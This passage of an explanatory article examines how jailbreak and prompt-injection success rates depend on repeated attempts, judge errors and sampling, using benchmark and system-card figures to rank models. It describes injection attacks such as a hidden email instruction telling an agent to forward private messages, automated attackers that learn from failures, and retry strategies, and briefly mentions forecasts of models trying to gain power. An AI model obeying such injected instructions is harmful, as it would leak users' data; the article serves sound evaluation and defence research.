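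An evaluator can get the benefits of both rules by judging each response several times, without requiring the model to repeat its answer. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones, its errors are independent, and a response counts only if the judge flags it in all three checks. Across 100 harmless responses, the chance of recording a false success falls from 63% with one check to 0.01% with three. A request that draws a harmful response 5% of the time would still count as a success in about 98% of 100-response tests.

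This removes only random errors. The keyword rule would accept a translated request on every pass. Different judges also often make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. When Schwinn and colleagues tested a judge on responses that all the other judges had got wrong, it was usually wrong too.

A varied panel can still change the result a great deal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five models from different companies recheck every success recorded by the attack's own scorer, and required at least four to agree. Against Claude Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of PAIR's recorded successes survived, compared with 54.4% of TAP's. Working back from the confirmed counts gives apparent success rates before the check of about 49% for PAIR and 16% for TAP. After the check, PAIR's rate was 7.7%, slightly below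 TAP's 8.5%. The two attacks covered different numbers of requests, so the comparison isn't precise, but the first scorer alone would have made PAIR look three times as strong as TAP.

The panel's judges also disagreed. Four classified between 58% and 67% of the flagged responses as harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified only 20% as harmful. A human check of a sample would help show which judges are more accurate.

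How much a single genuine success matters also depends on whether the attacker can recognize it. Someone who wants a phishing email can read 100 responses and pick a usable one, and someone who wants a malicious program can run each response to test it. For them, the refusals and nonsense only take time to sort through. But a person without training in chemistry may not be able to tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. That person is in the same position as the programmer with incomplete tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

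## What benchmarks, developers and government testers report

The best-known academic benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, score answers generated with greedy decoding. Some developers and government testers now publish success rates after 10, 15 or 200 attempts, though mostly for a different kind of attack.

### Public benchmarks

Recent studies still test at temperature 0, as these benchmarks do, sometimes for a good reason. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* used it in its persona experiments so that any change in the score would come from the persona and not from random sampling.

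Researchers choose their own sampling settings when they use StrongREJECT's requests or grading instructions. Angell and colleagues used a temperature of 1, for example, and Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8. A reader who knows only that a paper "used StrongREJECT" therefore doesn't know the temperature or the number of attempts. The MLCommons benchmark assumes that an attacker controls only the message, but that assumption alone doesn't limit how many times the attacker may try.

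The papers that introduced PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA each used a different temperature. The number of responses allowed per request can also differ, even for the same attack. PAIR may collect up to 90 in JailbreakBench and up to 9 in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, while Beyer and colleagues put its limit at 60. If each response had a 5% chance of success and PAIR's revisions didn't help, it would score 99% with 90 responses, 37% with 9 and 95% with 60.

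### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) reads while working for the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests and abilities, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of private messages.

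The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at jailbreaks and prompt injections. But injections are often easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent took the harmful action. This avoids much of the trouble with relying on judges to decide whether text is harmful.

A model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another, and even small differences in where the text comes from can matter. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests why pasted text is harder to handle. Text that a tool fetches is labeled as tool output, while pasted text sits inside the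 user's message, where the model can tell only from the wording that someone else wrote it.

### Government tests and a shared benchmark

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of "agent hijacking", its name for this kind of prompt injection. When its staff tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rate would have reached nearly 100% if every attempt in every case had a 57% chance of success, so about a fifth of the cases must have had little or no chance of success however often the staff tried.

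CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later worked with model developers and Gray Swan, an AI security company, on a prompt injection benchmark whose attacks come from public competitions. In one competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, an average of about 500 per model in each scenario. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

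These percentages depend heavily on which attempts are averaged. The competition counted every attempt, including failures by people still experimenting. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, nine times the competition's rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also gives success rates of 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success on every target, these rates would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rate was therefore close to this prediction after ten attempts, but harder cases slowed the rise after that.

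For the version of the benchmark that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
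| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The order is the same at all three budgets. The scores for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs, though, so the true success rate could easily be half or twice as high.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other companies' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most scored between 24% and 53%. Anthropic concludes that its models are substantially more robust. The gaps are wide enough to make that plausible, but the test conditions differed. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while the others may have had some. Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on the scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, where Fable 5.1 was weakest.

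The choice of models also affects the comparison. Models that served as targets in the competitions do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out. This is fairer than including them, but it means that each remaining model faces attacks developed on other models, while a determined attacker would tailor attacks to the model itself.

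### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained one version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. A similar test has 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

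The results include two rates. The share of all attempts that succeed estimates the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, like ASR@1. The share of scenarios with at least one success corresponds to ASR@200. The computer-use results below are for tests without injection safeguards. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
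|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 |

Fable 5.1 looks safest by number of successful attempts, while Opus 5 with thinking looks safest by number of scenarios with at least one success. But this reversal comes from only two successes against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios, and five against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Anthropic attributes the difference in successful attempts to noise, which is surely right.

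The ranking of Fable 5 and Opus 5 without thinking reverses depending on whether one counts successful attacks or the scenarios in which they occurred. Shade succeeded about 70 times against Fable 5 and about 100 times against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in six scenarios on Fable 5 and only four on Opus 5. This matches the pattern of the hypothetical models A and B, where one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. With 14 scenarios, a difference of two is still weak evidence.

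VentureBeat reports an older result in which a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so each scenario probably moves the score by about seven points. In a coding environment, 200 attempts on the same model produced no successes.

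### A stronger attacker changes the order more than a larger budget

Gray Swan later trained a second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The results below are for models with thinking and without injection safeguards.

| Model | First Shade, attempts | First Shade, scenarios | Second Shade, attempts | Second Shade, scenarios |
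|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first version and clearly less robust against the second. Sonnet 5 ranks first against both, so its lead is the best-supported result in the table.

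The second version also shows a drawback of giving a strong attacker many attempts. After 200 attempts it had succeeded in at least 36 scenarios against every model, so the number of scenarios barely distinguishes the models, although the share of successful attempts still ranges from 19% to 91%. Testing only one greedy answer can also make models look alike, in that case because almost no attacks succeed.

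Adding the injection safeguard cuts the attack success rate to 12.80% of attempts for Fable 5.1 and 15.76% for Sonnet 5, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. Sonnet 5 still leads when counted by scenario, with 35 to Fable 5.1's 36. The same table can therefore support either ranking, though a difference of one scenario means little.

Anthropic calls this threat model "highly permissive" because Gray Swan optimized the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on. The absolute rates are therefore stress-test results rather than forecasts of real-world rates.

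### Which model was actually under test

Much of the weakness attributed to Fable 5.1 in these coding tests comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes requests to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags them as related to cyberattacks. In the test with the first Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

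With the second Shade, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, and these produced every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly succeeded. The table therefore mostly compares Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5, which had no requests passed on. Fable 5.1 could still be vulnerable, because the classifier may have removed the most dangerous requests. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier test with Shade, Opus 4.8 under its own name failed on 7.03% of attempts.

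The score with fallbacks is the relevant one for a company that wants to use Fable 5.1, because its agents would be subject to the same fallbacks. That score would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether one model's training worked better than another's.

Gray Swan also found that its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because the default had changed and the test didn't set the option. The wrong label could easily have changed a ranking, since thinking makes a large difference in some of these tests. For example, the second Shade succeeded on 19% of its attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking and on 40% without.

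### What developers report about jailbreaks

Anthropic also tests models with plain harmful requests, without using repeated attempts in this way. These tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages and measure the share of prompts that get a harmless response. Anthropic tested four models both without a system prompt and with the one from its chat website. Fable 5.1 had the lowest share without a system prompt, at 94.7%, but reached 99.5% with it, practically tied for the highest. Anthropic publishes both figures, so readers can see that the models' ranking depends on the system prompt.

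Another test sent each of 61 malicious requests to a coding agent ten times. Averaged over all the runs, Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 90.3% of the time, and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. If one answer in ten attempts counts as a success for the attacker, the attacker's success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 64% for Mythos 5.1 and from about 16% to 83% for Opus 5. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the averages which model is safer against ten attempts. Anthropic has the ten results for each request and could settle the question by counting the requests that were answered at least once.

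The test in Anthropic's report closest to a repeated-attempt jailbreak test is an automated one with a much larger budget. A language model without safety training acts as the attacker and can call the model under test up to 400 times. The attacker is told when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal that a program can verify, so a plausible but useless answer doesn't count. Across eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This result isn't comparable to an ASR@400, because the attacker adapts to earlier results and its 400 calls are therefore not independent samples.

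Outside testers made more attempts. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours of testing and didn't get a complete working exploit from that model alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything usable as a weapon. These totals cover many tasks and approaches, so they can't be turned into a success rate after a given number of attempts. They are still evidence that a few thousand attempts by professionals may not be enough to succeed.

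Other developers publish less of this detail. VentureBeat found no success rates for repeated injection attempts in the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings in a robustness section of about a page. Without results from each company for the same number of attempts, a buyer can't rank models from the companies' own reports and has to rely on shared tests such as Gray Swan's.

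### From a small test to billions of requests

A popular chatbot may answer billions of requests, far more than any evaluator can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for estimating what will happen at that scale. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour of interest. This is the same as the per-request success probability. Unlike SABER, which predicts what happens when someone repeats the same request, their method deals with a growing number of different requests.

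Their main finding is that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. A simplified version of the argument shows why it might. Let $S(x)$ be the share of all possible queries with a probability above $x$. Among $n$ queries picked at random, about $n\,S(x)$ lie above $x$, so the largest one is typically near the value that solves

$$n\,S(x) = 1.$$

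If $S(x)$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ over the relevant range, the largest probability grows in proportion to $n^{1/a}$. This growth appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes, and an evaluator can extend the line beyond the data.

Suppose the largest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.03% among 1,000. If it keeps tripling with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 0.8% among a million. An evaluator who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would most likely have seen nothing wrong. The method works only if the evaluator can measure very small probabilities, which takes many samples per query or a technique such as the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used. The trend must also level off eventually, because no probability can exceed 100%.

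Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by the model to gain power. The forecasts extended to as many as 1,000 times the number of queries tested. At that range, a test of 1,000 queries would cover a million requests but not a billion.

The argument depends on future queries being drawn from the same population as the test queries. That is reasonable for ordinary users whose habits stay the same, but an attacker searches for the worst query and may find it long before random sampling would.

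### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic argues that 200 attempts per scenario is more than most real attackers would have. Attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and each further attempt raises the chance that someone notices. This is a good argument when the attacker has one particular victim.

It is weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which target falls victim. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had an independent 0.07% chance of obeying it, roughly the rate for Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. Each recipient would see only one suspicious message. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since an email that fails on one agent will tend to fail on identical agents elsewhere.

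Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot requires an account, which the provider can rate-limit, monitor for suspicious patterns and close. Rate limits mainly slow attackers down, so they protect much better against attacks that need thousands of samples than against those that need a few dozen. At 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts would take more than three months, while 50 could be made in an afternoon.

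Account closures cap the number of attempts, but at a point that depends on luck. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each refused attempt leads the provider to close the account with probability $q$. The chance of a success before the account closes is then

$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is 50% if $q$ is also 1%, and 9% if $q$ is 10%. The effect on rankings can be large. Model A always complies with the same 20% of requests and always refuses the rest, so closing accounts doesn't make it more robust. Closing accounts makes Model B much more robust, because it complies with any request 5% of the time and an attacker would otherwise be able to keep retrying.

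| Chance that a refused attempt closes the account | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 20% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |

The order reverses when $q$ is about 21%. Which of these two models is safer to host depends on how closely the provider monitors its users, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Published ASR figures usually don't account for monitoring.

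None of these limits applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. There is no account to close and no provider to see the refusals, and another attempt takes only a little computing time. Someone interested in a single request could easily match the 10,000 answers per request that Angell and colleagues drew. People with the weights can also change the system prompt or the model itself, so even ASR@10,000 doesn't measure the worst they could do.

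To compare the robustness of two models, testers must allow the same number of attack attempts on each. Different numbers make more sense for comparing the risk of hosting one model with the risk of releasing the other's weights. A careful provider might reasonably judge the hosted model by its ASR after ten or fifty attempts, but the released model needs a test with thousands.

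## How many requests and samples a ranking needs

Two evaluators who test the same model under identical settings can report different scores because each uses a limited number of requests and responses. A ranking is reliable only if the gaps between models are larger than these chance differences.

### Requests and responses

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. For jailbreaks, this means that a different sample of requests might have been easier or harder to jailbreak, and that the same requests might have drawn different responses. If an evaluator collects $m$ responses to each of $n$ requests, the variance of the average score is

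$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nm}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of requests and the second from the random draws. The earlier formula for the variation between seeds, $\sqrt{F/2n}$, is the square root of the second term with $m=1$.

The table gives the standard error (the square root of this variance) when success probabilities follow the earlier Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 9%.

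| Responses per request | 100 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

With 100 requests, going from one response per request to ten halves the standard error, but adding more responses can't bring it below 1.2 points. A total of 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 0.9 points if they come from 1,000 requests answered once, compared with 1.5 points from 100 requests answered ten times. Repeats make more sense when each new request takes a lot of compute, as with GCG, which runs a separate search for every request.

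The first term drops out if the evaluator cares only about the requests in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions. But the requests in a jailbreak benchmark represent all the others an attacker might send. Error bars based only on rerunning the same requests with new seeds leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests.

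Greedy decoding makes a score easier to reproduce but no more precise. It removes the variance from sampling responses but usually increases the variance between requests, because every request scores either 0 or 1. In an example from Miller, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. With 100 requests, the standard error is 5 percentage points, the same as with one sampled response per request. Averaging many sampled responses per request would reduce it to 2.9 points.

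A common mistake is to count every response as an independent observation. With 100 requests and ten responses each, this would give a standard error of 0.9 points in the Beta example instead of the correct 1.5. Monteuuis and colleagues make this mistake by basing their confidence intervals on 5,000 combinations of 1,000 prompts and five seeds. For a score of 50%, their method gives a margin of 1.4 points either way. If all five seeds always led to the same verdict, the correct margin would be 3.1 points.

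### The interval around one score

In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack on a deterministic model succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for its success rate. Common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 requests, and many papers use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 requests. With 25 successes in 50 requests, the interval is about 36% to 64%. Narrowing it to three points either way takes about 1,070 requests.

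A 95% confidence interval is usually calculated as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method with fewer than a few hundred data points, because it usually understates the uncertainty. The method fails when a model is so safe that no attack succeeds. With 100 requests, it then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

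### Did Gemma and Llama really change places?

In the GCG experiment, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per request and less safe with fifty. To check whether chance could explain this, divide the difference between the two scores, $a$ and $b$, by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n}+\dfrac{b(1-b)}{n}}}.$$

If the models were equally safe, $z$ would be more than 1.96 away from zero only about 5% of the time. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* gives two slightly different sets of scores for this comparison, both based on 100 requests. The table shows the absolute value of $z$.

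| Scores | Answers per request | Gemma | Llama | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG experiment | 1 | 20% | 37% | 2.7 |
| GCG experiment | 50 | 87% | 79% | 1.5 |
| Overview of five attacks | 1 | 25% | 32% | 1.1 |
| Overview of five attacks | 50 | 73% | 65% | 1.2 |

A ranking reverses only if both differences are real. In the GCG experiment, Gemma's advantage with one answer is clear, but its disadvantage with fifty answers could easily be chance. In the overview, neither difference is clear.

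There is better evidence that repeated sampling affects Gemma more than Llama. In the GCG experiment, Gemma's score rose by 67 points and Llama's by 42. Treating the four scores as independent gives a $z$ of about 3 for the difference between these rises, though in the overview it is only 1.6. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that Gemma loses its lead, but not that it falls behind Llama.

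An eight-point gap can be enough to support a ranking in a larger test. If the scores of 87% and 79% had come from all 300 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright, $z$ would be 2.6.

A statistically significant difference between two models rules out chance, but not errors by the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 StrongREJECT requests, estimating the scores from a chart. With an automatic judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Sonnet 78.9%, which gave $z = 2.9$ for the difference. With human labels, the scores were 92% and 90%, and $z$ fell to 0.87. The judge had underestimated Sonnet's safety more than o1's, and no significance test on its verdicts could have detected that.

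### Comparing the models request by request

The calculation above uses only the models' total scores. A paired test compares the two models on each request, so differences in difficulty that affect both models cancel out. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the two models' results differ and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would explain.

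The published totals of 87 and 79 successes don't show how many requests succeeded on both models. The table gives three possible overlaps and the p-value for each, which is the probability of a split at least that uneven if the models were equally safe.

| Both jailbroken | Only Gemma | Only Llama | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 0.008 |
| 77 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 0.04 |
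| 66 | 21 | 13 | 0 | 0.23 |

Gemma's disadvantage at fifty answers would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if GCG jailbroke Llama but not Gemma on at most two requests. This is easy to check with the verdicts for each request.

A paired test needs a table that lists the request, model, attempt number and verdict. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that runs paired tests on such tables. Two papers that publish only their totals can't be compared this way, even if they used the same requests.

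Pairing works best together with repeated sampling, because the random draws for two models have nothing in common to cancel. Miller gives a formula for the number of requests needed to detect a gap of $\delta$ between models A and B. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% threshold, it is

$$n\approx\frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{m}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of $p_A-p_B$ across requests, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the averages of $p(1-p)$ for each model. The next table applies it to two models whose success probabilities both vary roughly as in Beta(0.4, 4), with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

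| True gap in ASR@1 | 1 response per request | 10 responses | Unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 requests | 90 | 50 |
| 3 points | 1,310 requests | 250 | 130 |
| 2 points | 2,940 requests | 560 | 300 |

A standard 100-request benchmark therefore can't reliably detect a five-point gap between models like these with one response per request, but it can with ten. Large gaps need much less data. About 40 requests are enough to tell 35% from 65%, even without pairing. Beyer and colleagues accept this as a fair defence of small datasets, which also let researchers test new ideas with few resources.

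Wang found a similar benefit in coding and mathematics tests, where random draws usually added more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The gain may be smaller for jailbreaks when one model has an unusual defence such as circuit breakers, because fewer requests are then hard for both models.

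### The probability that one model ranks above another

A bootstrap estimates how often a ranking would change if the test used different requests. It treats the collected data as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new tests from it:

1. Pick $n$ requests at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats.
2. For each one, keep all the responses from both models together.
3. Compute both models' scores and note which is higher.
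4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each model came out on top.

Gemma has the higher ASR in about 99% of these resampled tests for the middle row of the McNemar table and about 90% for the bottom row. A two-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to about 97.5%, so the bottom row falls short of significance.

Resampling requests while keeping each request's responses together already accounts for the randomness of the responses. Resampling the responses as well would count that noise twice. It would also bias ASR@50 downward, because drawing 50 times with replacement from 50 responses leaves out about 36% of them on average, which can easily include a rare success.

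An evaluator needs to resample seeds separately only when one seed affects every request. For example, if five fine-tuned models differ in their training seed, the evaluator should resample whole models as well as requests. Five seeds are too few to measure the variation between training runs well, but ignoring it would wrongly treat one run as typical.

### Ranking more than two models

Ranking the 33 models and defences in HarmBench involves 528 pairwise comparisons. If all 33 were equally safe, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would still produce about 26 false differences. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/528 and each larger one with a slightly less strict threshold.

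Chandrahas applied this correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps, but it requires per-question results, and only the total scores were public. Jailbreak benchmarks usually have less than a twentieth as many items as MMLU.

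In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) turn such comparisons into a range of possible ranks for each model. If rank 1 is the safest of $M$ models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly safer, and its worst is $M$ minus the number that are significantly less safe. Here are the ranges, calculated using unpaired comparisons and Holm's correction, for the five models that Angell and colleagues tested on 313 plain requests.

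| Model | Rank with one greedy answer | Rank with 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1–4 | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 1–4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1–4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1–4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 5 |

The greedy test only shows that the smallest Llama model is the least safe. After 10,000 answers, all five models have distinct ranks, assuming the judge's errors don't favour any of them.

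These ranges also depend on what the evaluator counts as a separate observation. Neuhof and Benjamini found that 15 models separated clearly when they treated every MMLU answer as independent, but many ranges overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, because models were good at different subjects. Changing the wording of the prompts mattered much less. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) also predicts the range of ranks a model might have on a new task.

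Harm categories may play the same role in jailbreak tests as subjects do in MMLU. One model can be safer than another on fraud but less safe on weapons, so results from 50 fraud requests are weak evidence about other categories. An evaluator who wants the ranking to apply to new kinds of harm should resample whole categories, which will usually give wider ranges.

### Why large attempt budgets need more data

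One response per request is enough for an unbiased estimate of ASR@1. Measuring ASR@50 directly takes at least 50 responses per request, and estimating it from fewer is risky because small errors in $p$ have much larger effects on ASR@50. If a request with $p = 2\%$ shows no success in a short run, estimating $p$ as zero understates ASR@1 by 2 percentage points and ASR@50 by 64.

Fifty responses per request solve this problem but still give only one yes-or-no result for each request. With Beta(0.4, 4), ASR@50 is 66%, and its standard error with 100 requests is 4.7 points. So 5,000 responses measure ASR@50 less precisely than 100 responses measure ASR@1, which has a standard error of 2.9 points. Even unlimited responses would only reduce the standard error of ASR@50 to 3.8 points, because requests vary so much in their chance of succeeding within fifty attempts. A ranking for persistent attackers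 therefore needs more requests as well as more responses.

### What to report

Researchers disagree about whether a paper must state the target model's temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues say it need not, and that papers comparing ranks need not report the attack's seed either, because neither affected the order of their attacks. They say papers should report at least the judge's temperature and how many harmful verdicts a prompt needs to count as a success, in both the search and the final test. For Best-of-N, they add the judge's temperature during the search.

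Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to define exactly what the score measures, including the attacker's resources and the rule for combining attempts. They count the temperature and system prompt as part of the system under test. In their test of Llama 2 13B, temperature mattered much more with 49 responses per request than with one.

The two findings are compatible, since the final test in the first study gave an attacker few chances to get one harmful response. But they support different advice, and the second study's is safer to follow. The evidence for leaving out the temperature comes from four attacks and what appears to have been a ten-prompt test, and reporting the temperature takes one line. Monteuuis and colleagues themselves call reporting it good practice.

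A compact standard for jailbreak rankings could look like this:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Requests | Their number, source and harm categories, and how the evaluator selected them |
| Target | Exact model version, system prompt, chat template, temperature, top-p and top-k, or that the provider fixes them |
| Attack | Number of search runs and seeds, and all responses used during the search |
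| Attempts | Responses per request, whether they share a prompt, and whether one success or all must count |
| Judge | Model, instructions, temperature, verdicts per response, and error rates for each target and attack |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that treat requests as the sample, and paired differences between models |
| Data | A verdict for every response, labelled by request, model, attack and attempt |

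The last item is the most useful to later researchers, who can run paired tests on the verdicts or apply a different success rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough for their analysis. Evaluators can publish the verdicts without the prompts or responses, so publication needn't give attackers anything they can use.
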